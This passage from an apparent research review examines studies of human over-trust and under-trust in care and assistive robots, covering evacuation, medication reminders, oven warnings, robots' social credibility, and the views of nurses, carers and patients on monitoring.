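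Some of that 40 per cent may not have suspected a fault. The answers counted as blaming the robot included "settings were updated", and an updated setting could be correct. Participants also chose a time before the questionnaire asked them to list every cause they could think of, so some may have followed the robot and picked 4 PM without much thought, then suspected a malfunction only afterwards.

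The video also did not reveal the right time. Participants had no memory of the events to rely on, only the word of a character they had just met. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the robot's schedule is wrong 2 per cent of the time, people misremember 5 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. When the robot and the person disagree and one of them is right, the robot is right 72 per cent of the time. If partners and children can edit the schedule and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the robot is right in only 32 per cent of such disagreements. Nobody watching the video could tell how reliable the schedule was, so there is no correct split to compare with 113 and 53.

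Choosing 4 PM was still arguably careless, because a swallowed tablet can't be taken back, while waiting until five leaves an hour to read the label or ring a pharmacist. But participants could choose to check only by answering "other", and nobody in the experiment was actually taking a tablet. Those who followed the robot also didn't rate it especially highly. They scored its reliability and competence at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 7, not significantly higher than the 4.25 from those who went with the user's memory.

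To show over-trust, an experiment would need a robot whose error rate the researchers know and the participants can learn. The evidence against the robot should be easy to see, such as "5 PM" printed on a label. Participants should have something to lose and have to act rather than say how they would act. A second group should get the same bad instruction from a person or a sheet of paper, since otherwise the result may only show that people tend to do as they are told. Earlier experiments met some of these conditions.

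### Obeying a robot that has just failed

The best-known of these studies, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), tested whether people would follow a robot during a fire alarm. Participants first followed a mobile robot to a meeting room, and half of them saw it go wrong on the way. Then artificial smoke spread, an alarm sounded, and the robot offered to lead them out. People followed it even if they had seen it fail earlier, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way.

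*Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017), a book chapter co-written by two of the experimenters, reports the reasons that participants gave. They often said that the robot knew more than they did, or that it could not fail. Many also reasoned that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. That last answer casts some doubt on the others, since it suggests that people were working out their motives afterwards.

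The chapter also mentions earlier versions of the experiment, set in a virtual building, in which most people who had seen the robot make a mistake refused to follow it in the emergency. The experimenters therefore expected similar caution in the physical building, but participants there followed the robot. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may increase over-trust, because a frightened person's safety seems to depend on the robot. Participants could also have had a good reason to follow it. An emergency robot might have detected that fire had blocked the usual exit, and one that guides people badly to meeting rooms may still have a working smoke sensor. The experiment comes closer than the medicine video to showing over-trust, because people had seen the robot's errors and had to physically follow it themselves. Its results are more relevant to a carer woken by an alarm at night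 than to one who has gradually stopped checking on the patient.

People can also trust a robot too much when there is no emergency. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues discuss an experiment they published in 2015. Forty people came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, expecting to have lunch with a friend, but found only the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

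The robot then asked visitors to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the password. Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were no less willing to do what it asked.

The researchers classed 26 of the 40 participants as having been on "autopilot", based on their explanations. One of them "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Six expressed regret. Eight referred to the experiment or said that they would not normally behave like that, and Salem and colleagues think the true number may be higher, because they never asked about it directly. Some visitors brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because a researcher told them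 to. Others thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they may reasonably have trusted the university not to let them ruin anyone's post.

Over-trust is generally hard to study in experiments. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve a study that puts people in real danger from a faulty robot, and participants who know that a committee has approved the study will feel safe. The researchers would like to observe people at home over long periods instead.

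Obeying a care robot can harm patients even if they don't trust it. Salem and colleagues describe a robot that malfunctions and repeats the reminder for a single dose several times, so that a person with dementia takes an overdose. The person only has to follow each reminder for this to happen, whatever they think of the robot.

### Three weeks without a mistake

The visitors in Hertfordshire met their robot only once. The experiment with the imaginary cat simulated how a family forms its opinion over weeks. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' average trust in the feeding robot rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. After the robot's three bad days in the fourth week, trust dropped to 3.4, and 64 of the 110 participants had lost the cat.

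Ullrich and colleagues showed half the participants a video in which the robot botched a meal, while the others saw it succeed. Trust was initially 3.5 in the first group and 6.5 in the second, but after a week of successful feedings it rose to 6.8 and 7.6. In the end, 52 per cent of those who had seen the failure lost the cat, against 64 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. If an installer shows a family what their robot does badly, the lesson may fade just as quickly.

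This experiment is better evidence of over-trust, because participants knew the rules. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food, and a check on any one of the three bad days would have saved it. One check every third day, or 2.3 a week, would therefore have been enough, and participants averaged that many in the third week. The cats died because the checks were badly spread, either because a few cautious people made most of them or because people bunched their checks together and left long gaps. A single gap of three days could be fatal, so a participant could lose the cat without trusting the robot blindly.

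But the worst drawback of checking for participants was a dull video of a car journey. People with pets lost the cat less often (51 per cent) than people without (63 per cent), but that difference was not significant either.

### What parents would let a child do

Carers often have to judge a robot on someone else's behalf. In *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about exoskeletons, wearable powered frames that help a child walk. The parents were asked how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing one. Fifty-three per cent would typically trust the child, and another 9 per cent would do so completely. The exoskeletons of the time gave limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions, and one manufacturer, Ekso Bionics,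 warned against using its devices on stairs.

Many parents also expected their children to try things the machines could not do. Fifty-nine thought their child would try to run in an exoskeleton, 27 expected climbing and 16 expected jumping. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that parents may be accepting too much risk because they expect the device to reduce it.

The survey can't establish that parents trusted the exoskeleton too much. The question was about trust in the child, and the parents never had to say how far they would trust the same child on the same stairs without the exoskeleton. A mother whose son already manages stairs with a handrail could give the same answer as one who believes that the machine will catch him. Predicting that a child will try to run also doesn't necessarily mean approving of it. One parent feared that the device would give her daughter "false confidence"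 and that she would fall, so her answer isn't evidence that she over-trusted the device herself.

The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups over two days, and about two-thirds of respondents had an advanced degree. Three-quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high share for such expensive equipment, and the researchers could not rule out that some people had answered more than once. *Trust and Pediatric Exoskeletons*, a later comparison of parents with clinicians by Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues, concedes that surveys may give only a limited picture of how people will behave.

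When asked about warnings, 46 per cent of parents wanted a call or text message on their phone if the child got into danger, which would suit a parent in another room or another building. About 14 per cent thought the device should stop working to protect the child, but if it stopped halfway up a staircase, that could cause the child to fall.

### Errors that cost a robot its users' trust

In some other studies, people do rate a robot lower for its mistakes. In one of them, *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022), 17 people, most of them over 60, sat opposite a small humanoid robot called NAO. One labelled cup on the table held a blue supplement for the daytime, and another held a red one for the night. With ten of the participants, the robot said it was time for the daytime supplement but told them to take the red pill. It asked whether that was clear, then apologised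 and named the blue one.

The ten people who saw the robot make an error rated their trust in it at 3.12 out of 5 on average, and the seven who saw no error rated it at 3.67. The researchers also varied the robot's manner. The warm robot offered to shake hands, asked how people were and expressed remorse. When the robot made no error, people trusted the warm version more than the cold one (4.11 against 3.33). When it made an error, they trusted both about the same (3.12 against 3.11). The groups were tiny, and three of them had only three or four people.

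A later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025), says trust was "significantly reduced" among participants who saw the error. Masala and Giorgi also co-wrote the pill study, which reported only averages for this comparison. A standard test on those averages gives a probability of about one in four that chance would produce so large a gap. The drop is believable, but nobody has established it. The experiment also can't show whether anyone would have taken the wrong pill, because the researchers had told participants not to swallow anything.

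Studies of physical help give firmer results, at least for younger people. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had a robot arm feed ten adults at a university (median age 26) and nine at an independent living facility (median age 83). The younger group also lay in a hospital bed while an earlier model of the Marquises' Stretch robot wiped shaving cream off their legs. Each task had nine trials. The first three went well, and the researchers included three deliberate errors among the other six. The feeding robot might scoop up nothing, tilt the spoon away from the person's mouth or fling food at them.

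Younger people's trust in the feeding robot fell after the first errors and stayed down. Their trust in the bathing robot also fell, but it recovered by the end even though the errors continued. The older group's ratings of the feeding robot did not change significantly at any point.

Two details count against the conclusion that older people forgive robots. When the researchers compared the change in the two age groups directly, they found no significant difference. And only four of the nine older participants reported seeing an error, against eight of the nine younger ones whose answers were recorded. Some of the other five may not have noticed a mistake, so they had nothing to forgive. Others may have noticed one but not mentioned it, since the question was only whether the robot had performed as they expected, and none of the older participants had any experience of robots to base an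 expectation on.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from comparing what people say with what they do. The Hertfordshire experiment measured both, and participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but obeyed it just as much. The pill and feeding studies measured only ratings, so people might still have obeyed a robot they had rated half a point lower. Questionnaires may also measure the wrong things. *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions* found that items describing a robot as sincere or moral did not fit how older people thought about it.

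The difference between ratings and behaviour cannot explain everything, because people in the virtual building did refuse to follow a robot that had failed. Urgency may explain why people who smell smoke act differently. Someone at a screen risks nothing by ignoring the robot and has time to remember its mistake, whereas someone who smells smoke has to act at once and may think it worse to ignore a robot that is right than to follow one that is wrong.

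How much error is acceptable depends on the task. Wald and colleagues suspect that people found the bathing errors less serious than the feeding ones. They also cite a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which people with motor impairments were willing to accept errors from a feeding robot up to 30 per cent of the time. That tolerance is reasonable when the error is spilled yoghurt, but it would be dangerous with heart medicine. Yet trust can carry over from one task to another. Masala and Giorgi describe an experiment in which a robot gave older adults advice about health supplements. They trusted it less on medicines if it had only described the supplements, but if it had recommended one, they kept trusting it when it recommended medicines for more severe conditions, even though they had seen no evidence that it knew about those medicines.

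The visibility of a robot's failures probably matters most for monitoring. People notice when a robot drops food in someone's lap or apologises for naming the wrong pill. But the cat-feeding robot's failures stayed hidden unless someone checked, and so would a monitoring robot's missed alerts. A wrong entry in a schedule also looks the same as a correct one. Studies in which people see a robot make mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how people would trust a robot whose failures go unseen. Their trust would probably keep rising, as it did in the first three weeks of the safari.

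Age is the hardest factor to judge. The participants averaged 41 in the medicine experiment and 26 in the cat experiment, and none of these studies set out to recruit people with dementia. The two studies that tested older people may differ mainly in how easy the error was to notice. The pill study used labelled cups, and the researchers told participants beforehand which colour was for the day. To notice the same robot's error, Brian Marquis would have to read the label or remember what someone had told him.

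## When a robot's safety warnings are ignored

Most people in those experiments did what the robot told them, sometimes despite good reason to doubt it. A household can also make the opposite mistake and stop listening to a care robot even when it is right. Two 2019 papers from the University of Hertfordshire explain how this could happen and why people need to give a robot some responsibility for it to protect anyone. For example, someone who doesn't think watching the oven is the robot's job has little reason to get up when the robot says the oven is on.

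### From bad manners to a kitchen fire

Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, begin with British safety law, which requires the risks of assistive robots to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A robot that watches the oven helps reduce a household's risk of fire. But reablement leaves the action to the user, so the robot's warning doesn't reduce the risk if she ignores it.

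A user's response to warnings can matter more than the accuracy of the robot's sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot notices nine out of ten occasions when the oven is on by mistake, and its user responds to half of its warnings. Together they deal with 45 per cent of the occasions. A perfect sensor would raise that to 50 per cent. With the original sensor, a user who responded to four out of five warnings would raise it to 72 per cent.

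Menon and Holthaus argue that users respond to a robot according to its social credibility, or how well it follows social norms. This credibility depends on how often and how urgently the robot interrupts, how close it comes, how it responds to feedback, how much trust it inspires and how well it conveys what it can do. Designers can build some of this in, for example by programming a robot never to follow anyone into the bathroom. The rest requires the robot to adapt, as when it may follow a small child into a bedroom but should stop as the child grows up.

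A badly judged interruption lowers a robot's credibility, though later good behaviour can restore it. Menon and Holthaus cite research in which users found a robot's reminders irritating if they came too often, in a mechanical voice or at a bad moment. Reminders are a large part of a care robot's work, so its ordinary duties can lower its credibility.

A user who has lost patience with the robot may switch it off, which people do more readily when they see it as a mere device. Or she may leave it on and ignore it, or mistake a warning for a malfunction and try to fix the robot while the oven stays on, much as airline pilots have tried to debug a cockpit system that behaved unexpectedly. In each case she misses the urgent warnings along with the trivial ones, because the same robot delivers both.

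The weakest part of the argument is the claim that good manners give a robot authority. Much of the evidence for it comes from other machines, such as a speed-warning system that drivers found helpful but irritating and wanted to be able to turn off. Menon and Holthaus also accept that people may trust an alarm system without thinking of it as sociable. The claim needed a test with a robot in a home.

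### Sudoku in the Robot House

Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian describe that test in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* Thirty people came one at a time to the Robot House, a four-bedroom home that the university uses for experiments. An experimenter showed each of them the oven and the switchable power sockets in the kitchen, explained that the robot could tell whether these were on, and pointed out the robot, a Pepper, charging in the bedroom. The participant then sat in the living room and tried to solve as many Sudoku puzzles as possible. The experimenter had said that the robot might interrupt and that the participant could decide whether to do anything about it.

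The robot was a Fetch, a wheeled machine with an arm. It inspected the house and came back with four warnings: the oven was on, some sockets were on, some sockets were still on, and another robot, Pepper, was overheating. The oven really was on, and the experimenters kept turning the sockets back on by remote control. They faked the overheating by showing made-up sensor readings on Pepper's screen, which made that warning hard to check.

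For half the participants, the robot followed social norms. It stayed at a comfortable distance, approached from the front with its head up, and began with "Excuse me?" It greeted the others with "Another one, then", passed too close, approached from behind with its head down, and began with "Hey!" The warnings had the same wording in both versions.

In an appendix to her guidance, Menon gives the percentage of people who responded to three of the four warnings. The counts in brackets are reconstructed.

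| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| The oven is on | 79% (11 of 14) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| Some sockets are on | not given | not given |
| Some sockets are still on | 71% (10 of 14) | 31% (5 of 16) |
| Pepper is overheating | 79% (11 of 14) | 56% (9 of 16) |

Both accounts of the experiment report 15 people in each group, but none of these percentages matches a whole number of people out of 15. Groups of 14 and 16 would fit all six percentages and still total 30, so one person probably ended up in the other group. This hardly changes the pattern, but the groups are so small that each person accounts for six or seven percentage points.

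Holthaus and colleagues called the study preliminary and did not expect statistically significant differences from so few people. They reported trends but published no statistical tests. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small groups, can be run on the reconstructed counts. By chance alone, a gap at least as large would occur with a probability of about .07 for the second socket warning, .14 for the oven and .26 for Pepper. The .07 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second socket warning was singled out for having the largest of several gaps.

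People who had just switched the sockets off had good reason to think the robot was mistaken when it reported that some were still on. The robot was right, and most people with the polite version went to look, while most people with the rude version stayed with their puzzles. Some who did get up for the rude robot, between 15 and 20 per cent according to Menon, which would be about three people, only looked around and left the hazard as it was. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* reports that people with the rude robot said they were checking whether it was "right".

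### Other explanations for the difference

The robots' scripted replies may have affected the results. The polite robot thanked people who acted on a warning and stayed silent if they did not. The rude robot said "Good" in both cases, so someone who ignored the warning about the oven could reasonably conclude that ignoring the one about the sockets would be fine too. A voice from behind may also be harder to follow than one from in front, regardless of how polite it is.

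It is also unclear how much less sociable the rude robot seemed. The polite robot scored higher for likeability (3.96 against 3.58) and lower for discomfort (1.80 against 2.29), but none of the differences was significant. It scored slightly lower for warmth (2.70 against 2.79), although Holthaus and colleagues write that it did better on every item.

Menon later described the experiment's results more confidently than the original paper did. She said that people with the polite robot consistently rated the hazards as more dangerous, but the paper reported no apparent difference. Her guidance says the experiment "demonstrated" a link between social credibility and safety, while the paper reported only "an indicative trend".

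The researchers planned a larger study, using the first to work out how many people they would need. University Alliance's *The Robot House at the University of Hertfordshire* (2021) describes a series of experiments on the question as under way, and the University of Hertfordshire (2025) was still offering the topic as a doctoral project. For now, the figures of 71 and 31 per cent justify running the larger study but don't reliably predict how a household would behave.

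### Saving the user's patience

Menon and Holthaus propose that a robot should be selective about when it interrupts the user. They call the level of social credibility at which the user may stop engaging with the robot the "disengagement threshold". As a robot approaches that level, it should handle minor matters more discreetly. It could move more slowly, lower its voice, put the message on its screen, or come over and wait for the user to speak first. It could also delay a prompt or, according to Menon's guidance, omit it. It would still give urgent warnings at full strength.

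For each prompt, the robot would weigh the risk of leaving it out against the credibility the robot would lose by giving it. It would also consider how close it already was to the threshold and how important its other tasks were. Users and carers could adjust the balance, for example by giving safety more weight for someone who needs a lot of care.

The table compares two robots over an invented day with a woman who lives alone. One always speaks at once, and the other starts rationing minor prompts when its credibility score is 45 or less. Each robot starts with a score of 60, and the disengagement threshold is 30. A spoken interruption lowers the score by 5 points if she is free and 10 if she is busy, while a silent message on the screen lowers it by 1.

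| Time | Prompt | What she is doing | Always speaks | Rations prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Heart tablet | Finishing breakfast | 55 | Speaks: 55 |
| 09:30 | Offer of a drink | Reading | 45 | Speaks: 45 |
| 11:00 | Hairdresser tomorrow | Talking on the phone | 35 | Uses the screen: 44 |
| 13:30 | Offer of a game | Watching a film | 25 | Leaves it out: 44 |
| 15:00 | Offer of a drink | Watching the film | 15 | Waits until the film ends: 39 |
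| 17:30 | Oven left on | Talking to a visitor | 5 | Speaks: 29 |

The first robot's score falls below the threshold at half past one, when it interrupts the patient's film to suggest a game. She has stopped listening by the time it warns her about the oven. The second robot still has 39 points, which is above the threshold, when it interrupts her visitor to give the same warning, so she goes to the kitchen.

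But the oven warning lowers the second robot's credibility to 29, just below the threshold, and she still has her evening tablet to take. Menon and Holthaus foresee this problem. A fire warning has to be loud and may come at a terrible moment, so a robot needs some credibility in reserve. They list greetings and conversation among what a robot could suspend when its credibility is low, although these may also be how it regains credibility.

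Some prompts seem minor but matter if the robot skips them repeatedly. Skipping one offer of a drink does no harm, but skipping it every busy afternoon could leave an older person dehydrated. A daughter who takes the robot's silence to mean that all is well would assume her mother had been drinking as usual, so the robot would need to report the prompts it skipped.

### Measuring a user's patience

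The social credibility scores in the table are made up. Holthaus (2021) writes in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?* that it is not entirely clear how to quantify social credibility. He thinks researchers would have to find out whether people consciously recognise a robot's behaviour as a deliberate social act.

He also separates credibility from acceptability. A robot that is impolite or interrupts a conversation can be unacceptable but still credible, because people sometimes do that too. One that pretends to share someone's feelings can be acceptable without being credible. On this view, saying "Hey!" need not make a robot less credible. The 2019 experiment may therefore have tested whether people obey a robot they find unpleasant, which is useful to know, but not whether they obey a less credible one.

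Lai and Mihailidis (2026), in *Remindful*, give good reasons not to trust a count of ignored prompts, which a designer might use to get around the problem. They installed tablets that displayed and spoke reminders in the homes of two people with dementia. One household acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders (83 per cent) in four weeks, and the other acknowledged 252 of 979 (26 per cent) in eight weeks.

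The man behind the second figure sometimes did the task after the reminder had expired, and appointments and delays kept him away from home at unpredictable times. The touchscreen was also hard to use. His low score therefore does not show that he had stopped listening. His wife found the prompts useful because they told her when to check on him. "It's a reminder for me, not for him," she said. If the robot had stopped prompting him because of his low score, she would have lost those reminders.

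Some of his frustration was real, though. When the tablet asked about a task he believed he had done, he said he no longer knew what he had done. The second socket warning put people in a similar position, but they could walk to the kitchen and check whether the warning was right. A man with dementia may have no way to check a reminder about something he did an hour ago, and politer wording wouldn't give him one. A small change did help in the other household, where the man responded better once the spoken reminders included his name, because he then realised they were meant for him.

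### A robot that staff unplugged

Even a polite, well-timed notification may not be enough. Rehm and Krummheuer (2024), in *When a notification at the right time is not enough*, describe a robot they built with Ida, a woman with a brain injury who lives in a Danish residential home and cannot remember the events of a day. Over 17 workshops, she and her carers helped design the robot, which had a green face and would play music before an appointment. Ida loved music and helped choose the song, and she smiled and sang when the robot played it in the workshops.

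The day after the researchers installed the robot in Ida's apartment, the staff said they had unplugged it. The robot had played music shortly before her physiotherapy, as intended, but Ida could not work out why there was music and became too agitated to go.

When Rehm and Krummheuer rewatched their recordings, they noticed how much the other people in the workshops had done. They had told Ida what the robot was for, waited for the music with her and greeted it as good news. Alone in her apartment, she heard the song but did not take it as a reminder. By Menon and Holthaus's account, the staff disengaged from the robot as completely as possible, even though it had not been rude, mistimed or wrong. The reminder had depended on people explaining it, and nobody had given them that job once the robot was in the apartment.

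The right way for a robot to give a warning varies between people. A participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* wanted a robot to know whether "the person likes being told or asked". The same study found that carers who noticed a relative's disorientation often chose not to correct it, to keep things calm. A carer who gets an alert and does nothing may therefore have made a considered decision.

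Children have a simpler reason to ignore a robot, which is that it cannot make them obey. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports on a home robot that gave 77 reminders to eight families. Parents saw that the robot could not enforce anything, and one child said the reminders did not motivate him much because "After all, it won't hit me". Parents did like its calm tone, and several thought their children took reminders better from the robot than from them.

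### Authority that the sensors have not earned

A robot's politeness doesn't indicate how well its sensors work. If politeness makes people more likely to act on a warning, they will follow a polite robot with a poor sensor more often than its accuracy justifies. The medicine and evacuation experiments tested for this kind of over-trust.

Menon and Holthaus argue that high credibility should reduce over-trust, because a credible robot, as they define it, also conveys what it can and cannot do, much as people know what to expect of an adult and of a child. That may be true of an ideal robot, but the polite robot in their experiment didn't tell people how often its sensors were wrong. It differed from the rude one only in its movements and a few phrases. The University of Hertfordshire notes that people with the polite robot were more likely to accept its assessment even when it contradicted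 their own experience. If the robot had been wrong about the sockets, that willingness would have been over-trust.

Later research also casts doubt on the idea that people reliably defer to polite machines. CATLab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) tested a computer aid without human features that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Bad etiquette made people rely on the aid more. It also improved their performance when the aid was at its most capable, but they found the work more demanding and felt less confident. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people may prefer a personable AI system but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic.

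The robot's role and apparent mood also seem to matter. *A Matter of Height* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Saunderson and Nejat in which people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority. In a 2012 study by Moshkina, also described in the paper, people responded sooner to a robot's request to evacuate if the robot seemed nervous and afraid, so a fire warning may work better if it sounds alarmed than if it sounds polite.

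Menon and Holthaus could still be right, because their argument is about irritation that builds up over time. A rude robot that interrupts a Sudoku session four times has little chance to become tiresome. Only a trial lasting several months in people's homes could show whether good manners keep them listening to the robot.

The danger of unearned authority depends on what the robot asks people to do. Someone who goes to look at the oven loses half a minute if the warning is false, and she finds out at once whether it was. People can safely let even a mediocre robot send them to the kitchen, as long as it doesn't do so too often. A reminder to take another heart tablet is different, because the user may be unable to tell whether it is correct and cannot undo a mistake. A pleasant manner makes a wrong reminder more dangerous, so the robot should direct her to something she can check, such as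 the compartments of a pill box. The people who went to see whether the rude robot was "right" behaved sensibly. Those who never got up are more worrying, as are the few who looked at the hazard and left it as it was.

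## What nurses, carers and patients want a robot to be responsible for

Other researchers have asked nurses, relatives, therapists and care-home residents what they want a robot to do, a question nobody asked the people in those experiments. Most like the idea of a robot that carries, lifts or measures. They are warier about letting it watch a patient without human supervision, and they disagree about who should be told what it finds. Very few had worked with a robot, so most of their answers are predictions.

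### Nurses who would still check the robot

For *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 registered nurses from four general medical wards of a public hospital in Singapore. The interviews, held between October 2023 and June 2024, lasted 60 to 90 minutes. All the nurses were women aged 21 to 32, and only one had more than five years' experience. Their wards had hosted small trials of robots that delivered supplies or showed patients educational material, but none of the nurses reported using a robot regularly.

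The nurses would happily let a robot lift and turn heavy patients, move them around the hospital, fetch water and look up information. They wanted to keep clinical judgement, comforting touch and conversations with distressed patients for themselves. One nurse thought being counselled by a robot would be "a bit weird".

The nurses expected to keep watching over patients' safety. "You still need to check the robot because it is about patient safety," one said, and another wanted nurses to know how to override it and take over. Nurses would then have to watch the robot as well as the patient. A colleague saw this problem and asked whether the robot would be "a helping hand or extra workload for us".

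One nurse, who put her view at "50–50", worried that staff might come to rely on the robot too much. She also wanted them to have time to get used to how reliable it was. Both wishes are sensible, but they conflict, because people check a machine less as they get used to it being reliable, as the owners of the imaginary cat did over three good weeks.

The interviews provide less evidence about monitoring than about lifting. The interviewers opened by describing robots that deliver medicine, move patients or keep them company, and Tan and colleagues list no example of a robot that watches a patient. The nurses' insistence on checking therefore applies to robots in general. The nurses were also at the start of their careers, when worries about being replaced may be strongest, and Tan and colleagues expect that senior nurses would talk more about governance. Tan and colleagues advise hospitals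 to name the people who monitor the robot's performance, respond when it malfunctions and decide when a human must step in.

### A robot that takes vital signs

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, did ask about monitoring. They recruited 298 people online who reported work experience in the health sector or some affiliation with it, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. They call the participants caregivers, though these criteria could also include hospital administrators. Each participant watched short videos of four robots and rated them on seven-point scales. One robot delivered supplies, one lifted patients into bed, one measured heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and one was an exoskeleton that helped patients walk.

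The table gives the average scores, with the American group first and the Mexican and Chilean group second.

| Robot | Useful in my job | Ethically acceptable | Intend to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.04 / 5.39 | 6.11 / 6.21 | 4.85 / 3.67 |
| Takes vital signs | 5.00 / 5.45 | 5.85 / 6.07 | 4.52 / 3.78 |
| Lifts patients into bed | 4.68 / 5.15 | 5.82 / 6.15 | 4.35 / 3.74 |
| Helps patients walk | 4.83 / 5.28 | 6.16 / 6.45 | 4.34 / 3.55 |

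Participants thought the monitoring robot was about as useful as the delivery robot, but they rated it lower on ethics than the delivery robot (by 0.20 points) and the exoskeleton (by 0.35). These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and an ethics score near 6 out of 7 suggests that participants had little objection to the monitoring robot.

The written answers help explain the reservation. One participant feared that trainees would no longer learn to take vital signs by hand. Another thought staff might rely on the robot and miss clinical clues that need human judgement. Others saw the few minutes spent taking a patient's blood pressure as part of the care, because the patient gets company and a chance to talk. But when participants wrote about the exoskeleton, they mostly described patients gaining independence. Londoño and colleagues conclude that people accept a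 robot more readily when it adds to what a patient can do than when it takes over a carer's skill.

Participants also wanted to know who would answer for a mistake. One asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient. Americans raised accountability more often, while Mexicans and Chileans wrote more about human relationships and about adapting robots to local conditions. The paper does not report how many participants raised each concern.

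The ratings may also be inflated, because participants read that monitoring robots improve accuracy and reduce human error before they watched the video of one. They might have given lower scores if the description had included how often the robot missed a deteriorating patient.

The last column shows that finding a robot useful doesn't necessarily mean intending to use it. The Mexican and Chilean group found every robot more useful than the Americans did, yet were less inclined to use any of them. The questions covered the next 12 and 24 months, and many of these participants mentioned the high cost of robots and unequal access to them. Their answers may reflect what their hospitals can afford as much as what they want.

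### What nursing-home staff want to be told

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would find a nursing-home resident, remind her about a therapy session and walk there with her. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In 30- to 45-minute interviews, they discussed each stage of the journey and chose the three values that mattered most for it from 14 cards, which included safety, privacy and autonomy. The researchers also ran two focus groups and showed a real robot to the residents in one.

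This robot's main job is to accompany residents, but it also has to monitor them on the way, because they could feel faint or trip in the corridor. Caregivers wanted a message saying whether the robot had found a resident, and an alert if it detected that she was unwell. Therapists wanted to know if she refused to come, so they could try to persuade her themselves. Both groups hoped the robot would carry reports between them on how each resident was and how therapy had gone. They also wanted to be able to step in, for example to help a resident dress before the robot led her out.

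Staff saw themselves as still in charge, with the robot keeping them informed. But the robot might be alone with a resident between the bedroom and the therapy room, and staff would assume she was fine unless they heard otherwise. One therapist explained that residents often stop and say they feel dizzy, and that the robot would have to hold them up because a message to staff might come too late. For those few seconds, the robot would be responsible for both watching the resident and acting.

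Residents had different concerns. One wanted assurance that anything told to the robot would stay confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition. If a resident tells the robot that she nearly fell last night, she may mean it as small talk, but a nurse would expect a monitoring robot to report it. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot.

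Some residents also wanted to walk back from therapy alone. A caregiver replied that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff might be unable to find them, so safety had to come first. All the groups agreed that residents could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade them first.

Different kinds of staff may also disagree. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a camera that would detect an older person's falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted to stop filming as soon as the person asked, but caregivers thought they needed to keep observing to do their job. Kim's team responded by designing software that analyses how the person's joints move without storing the camera's pictures.

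### The man who did not want his falls reported

*Robots and the Division of Healthcare Responsibilities* (Jenkins and Draper, 2014) reports more of the views of relatives and older people living at home. It draws on 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Nine groups consisted of older people, six of relatives and other unpaid carers, and six of paid carers. The participants discussed four fictional people who already had a robot, and were not choosing one for their own homes.

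One of these was Louis, who is 75 and falls regularly. His robot can alert his family, but he doesn't let it, because he can usually get up with its help. Once he couldn't, and he lay there for some time and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law then had to give him extra care. The family now want to reprogram the robot to report his falls.

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) had proposed an ethical framework that gives priority to the older person's autonomy, at least for people mentally capable of deciding for themselves. On that view, Louis has a strong claim to keep his falls private. Most people in the focus groups, including the older people, either leaned towards safety or felt torn. Although the risk of falling may be his to take, his daughters-in-law nurse him afterwards. One older participant pointed out that the family already brought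 Louis food and did his laundry, so there was "a bit of a quid pro quo".

Paid carers were more inclined to defend an older person's choices, and a few of them distrusted families. One French carer said loving relatives could behave "like tyrants" without realising it. Paid carers and older people were also more worried about relatives seeing health information from the robot than about professionals seeing it. This complicates monitoring at home, where a relative who lives nearby may be the only person able to respond to an alert.

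Paid carers realised that a robot recording information about the patient might also record how well they did their own work. In another scenario, a woman called Marie is not honest with her nurse about how little she moves. The robot's records would expose her, and one Dutch carer welcomed that, saying that patients "cannot cheat". A British carer preferred the nurse and patient to look at the records together. Marie might experience that as help, but feel policed if the same sensor were used to catch her out.

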